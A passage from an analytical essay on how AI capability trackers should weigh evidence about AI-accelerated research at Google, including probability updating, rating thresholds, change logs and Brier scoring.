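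The least charitable explanation is that each statement suited its audience. Google might have to add safeguards if it found that AI speeds up research, while a story of rapid self-improvement appeals to investors. Google can defend both statements because "significant" and "major" have no stated thresholds.

Outside evidence does not resolve the conflict either. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's view that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This makes a similar effect at Google more plausible, but the companies may organise their research differently. METR's estimate is too uncertain to support Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation, which puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR also said that much of the confidential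 evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, so even access to a company's private data may not settle the question.

Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. That fits Google's finding that humans remain involved, but the agents worked alone on one problem, so the result shows little about how much AI helps a human team. Better tests may be hard to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

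For now, a tracker should keep the October finding, including the words "end-to-end", as its main entry because the report is more specific than the interview, which should be added as a provisional item. If the tracker had thought a significant acceleration was 20% likely, and considered Kavukcuoglu's remark twice as likely if one had occurred than if it hadn't, the remark would raise the probability to 33%. That would justify asking Google for the data, but not reversing the entry.

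### How strong the evidence must be

Researchers disagree about how much proof governments should demand before they act on AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a high standard of proof can become a reason to neglect risks. Companies control much of the evidence, some harms are difficult to measure, and a new kind of harm has no record before it first occurs. The paper notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks.

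Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, put more emphasis on grounding policy in credible scientific evidence. But they also want policy to generate that evidence, through testing before release, greater transparency, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. The two papers therefore recommend many of the same first steps for governments. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues worry more about governments waiting too long.

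A tracker can avoid much of the dispute by separating its estimate from the decision about what to do. The danger a capability would pose is a reason to act at a lower probability, just as the harm from missing something justifies reading an unlikely report, but that danger shouldn't change the estimated probability that the capability exists. In the software-flaw example, a tracker that estimates a 56% probability could warn security agencies immediately and leave its published rating unchanged.

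The tracker needs to set the threshold for changing a rating in advance. With a threshold of 80%, an analyst who treated the announcement and the demonstration as independent would reach 81% and change the rating based only on evidence from the developer. An analyst who accounted for the connection between them would reach 56%, and would change the rating only after the independent replication.

A single threshold can make ratings flip back and forth. If a second outside team failed to confirm the claim, and its result also had a likelihood ratio of 0.22, the probability would fall from 93% to about 74%, just below the threshold. The tracker could avoid this by raising a rating at 80% but withdrawing it only below 50%. Some mistaken ratings would then last longer, so the tracker should show the current probability next to each rating.

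### Change logs and scores

A change log lets readers follow these decisions. Each entry should give the old and new judgements, the date, the evidence for the change and what would reverse it. It should also state whether the judgement changed because AI had changed, because new evidence had arrived, or because the tracker had altered its method or corrected an error. Without that label, a reader could mistake the revision of GPT-6 Astra's ECI score from 166 to 169 for an improvement in the model. The log should also include decisions to leave a rating unchanged if the evidence was strong enough to make the tracker consider changing it.

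Trackers can use the log to score their past judgements. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecast of 81% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.66 if it is false, while a forecast of 56% scores 0.19 or 0.31. If 56% of such claims prove true, an analyst who says 81% because they counted one company's evidence twice will average 0.31, and one who says 56% will average 0.25, so the error will eventually show up in the scores.

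Index makers can test their methods in a similar way. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in frontier models up to September 2024 and compared the forecast with what followed. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived that month. They deliberately chose a difficult starting date, which makes the test more informative than if they had chosen one to make the method look good.

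Scoring works only for claims that somebody can eventually settle. People may never agree on whether AI is "a major factor in Google's progress". A tracker could instead estimate the chance that Google's next safety report will find a significant end-to-end acceleration, and check that estimate when the report comes out. The forecast would be about what Google will report, which may differ from what is happening inside the company. The log should also show how many claims were never settled, because a tracker could otherwise improve its average by leaving its worst judgements unresolved.
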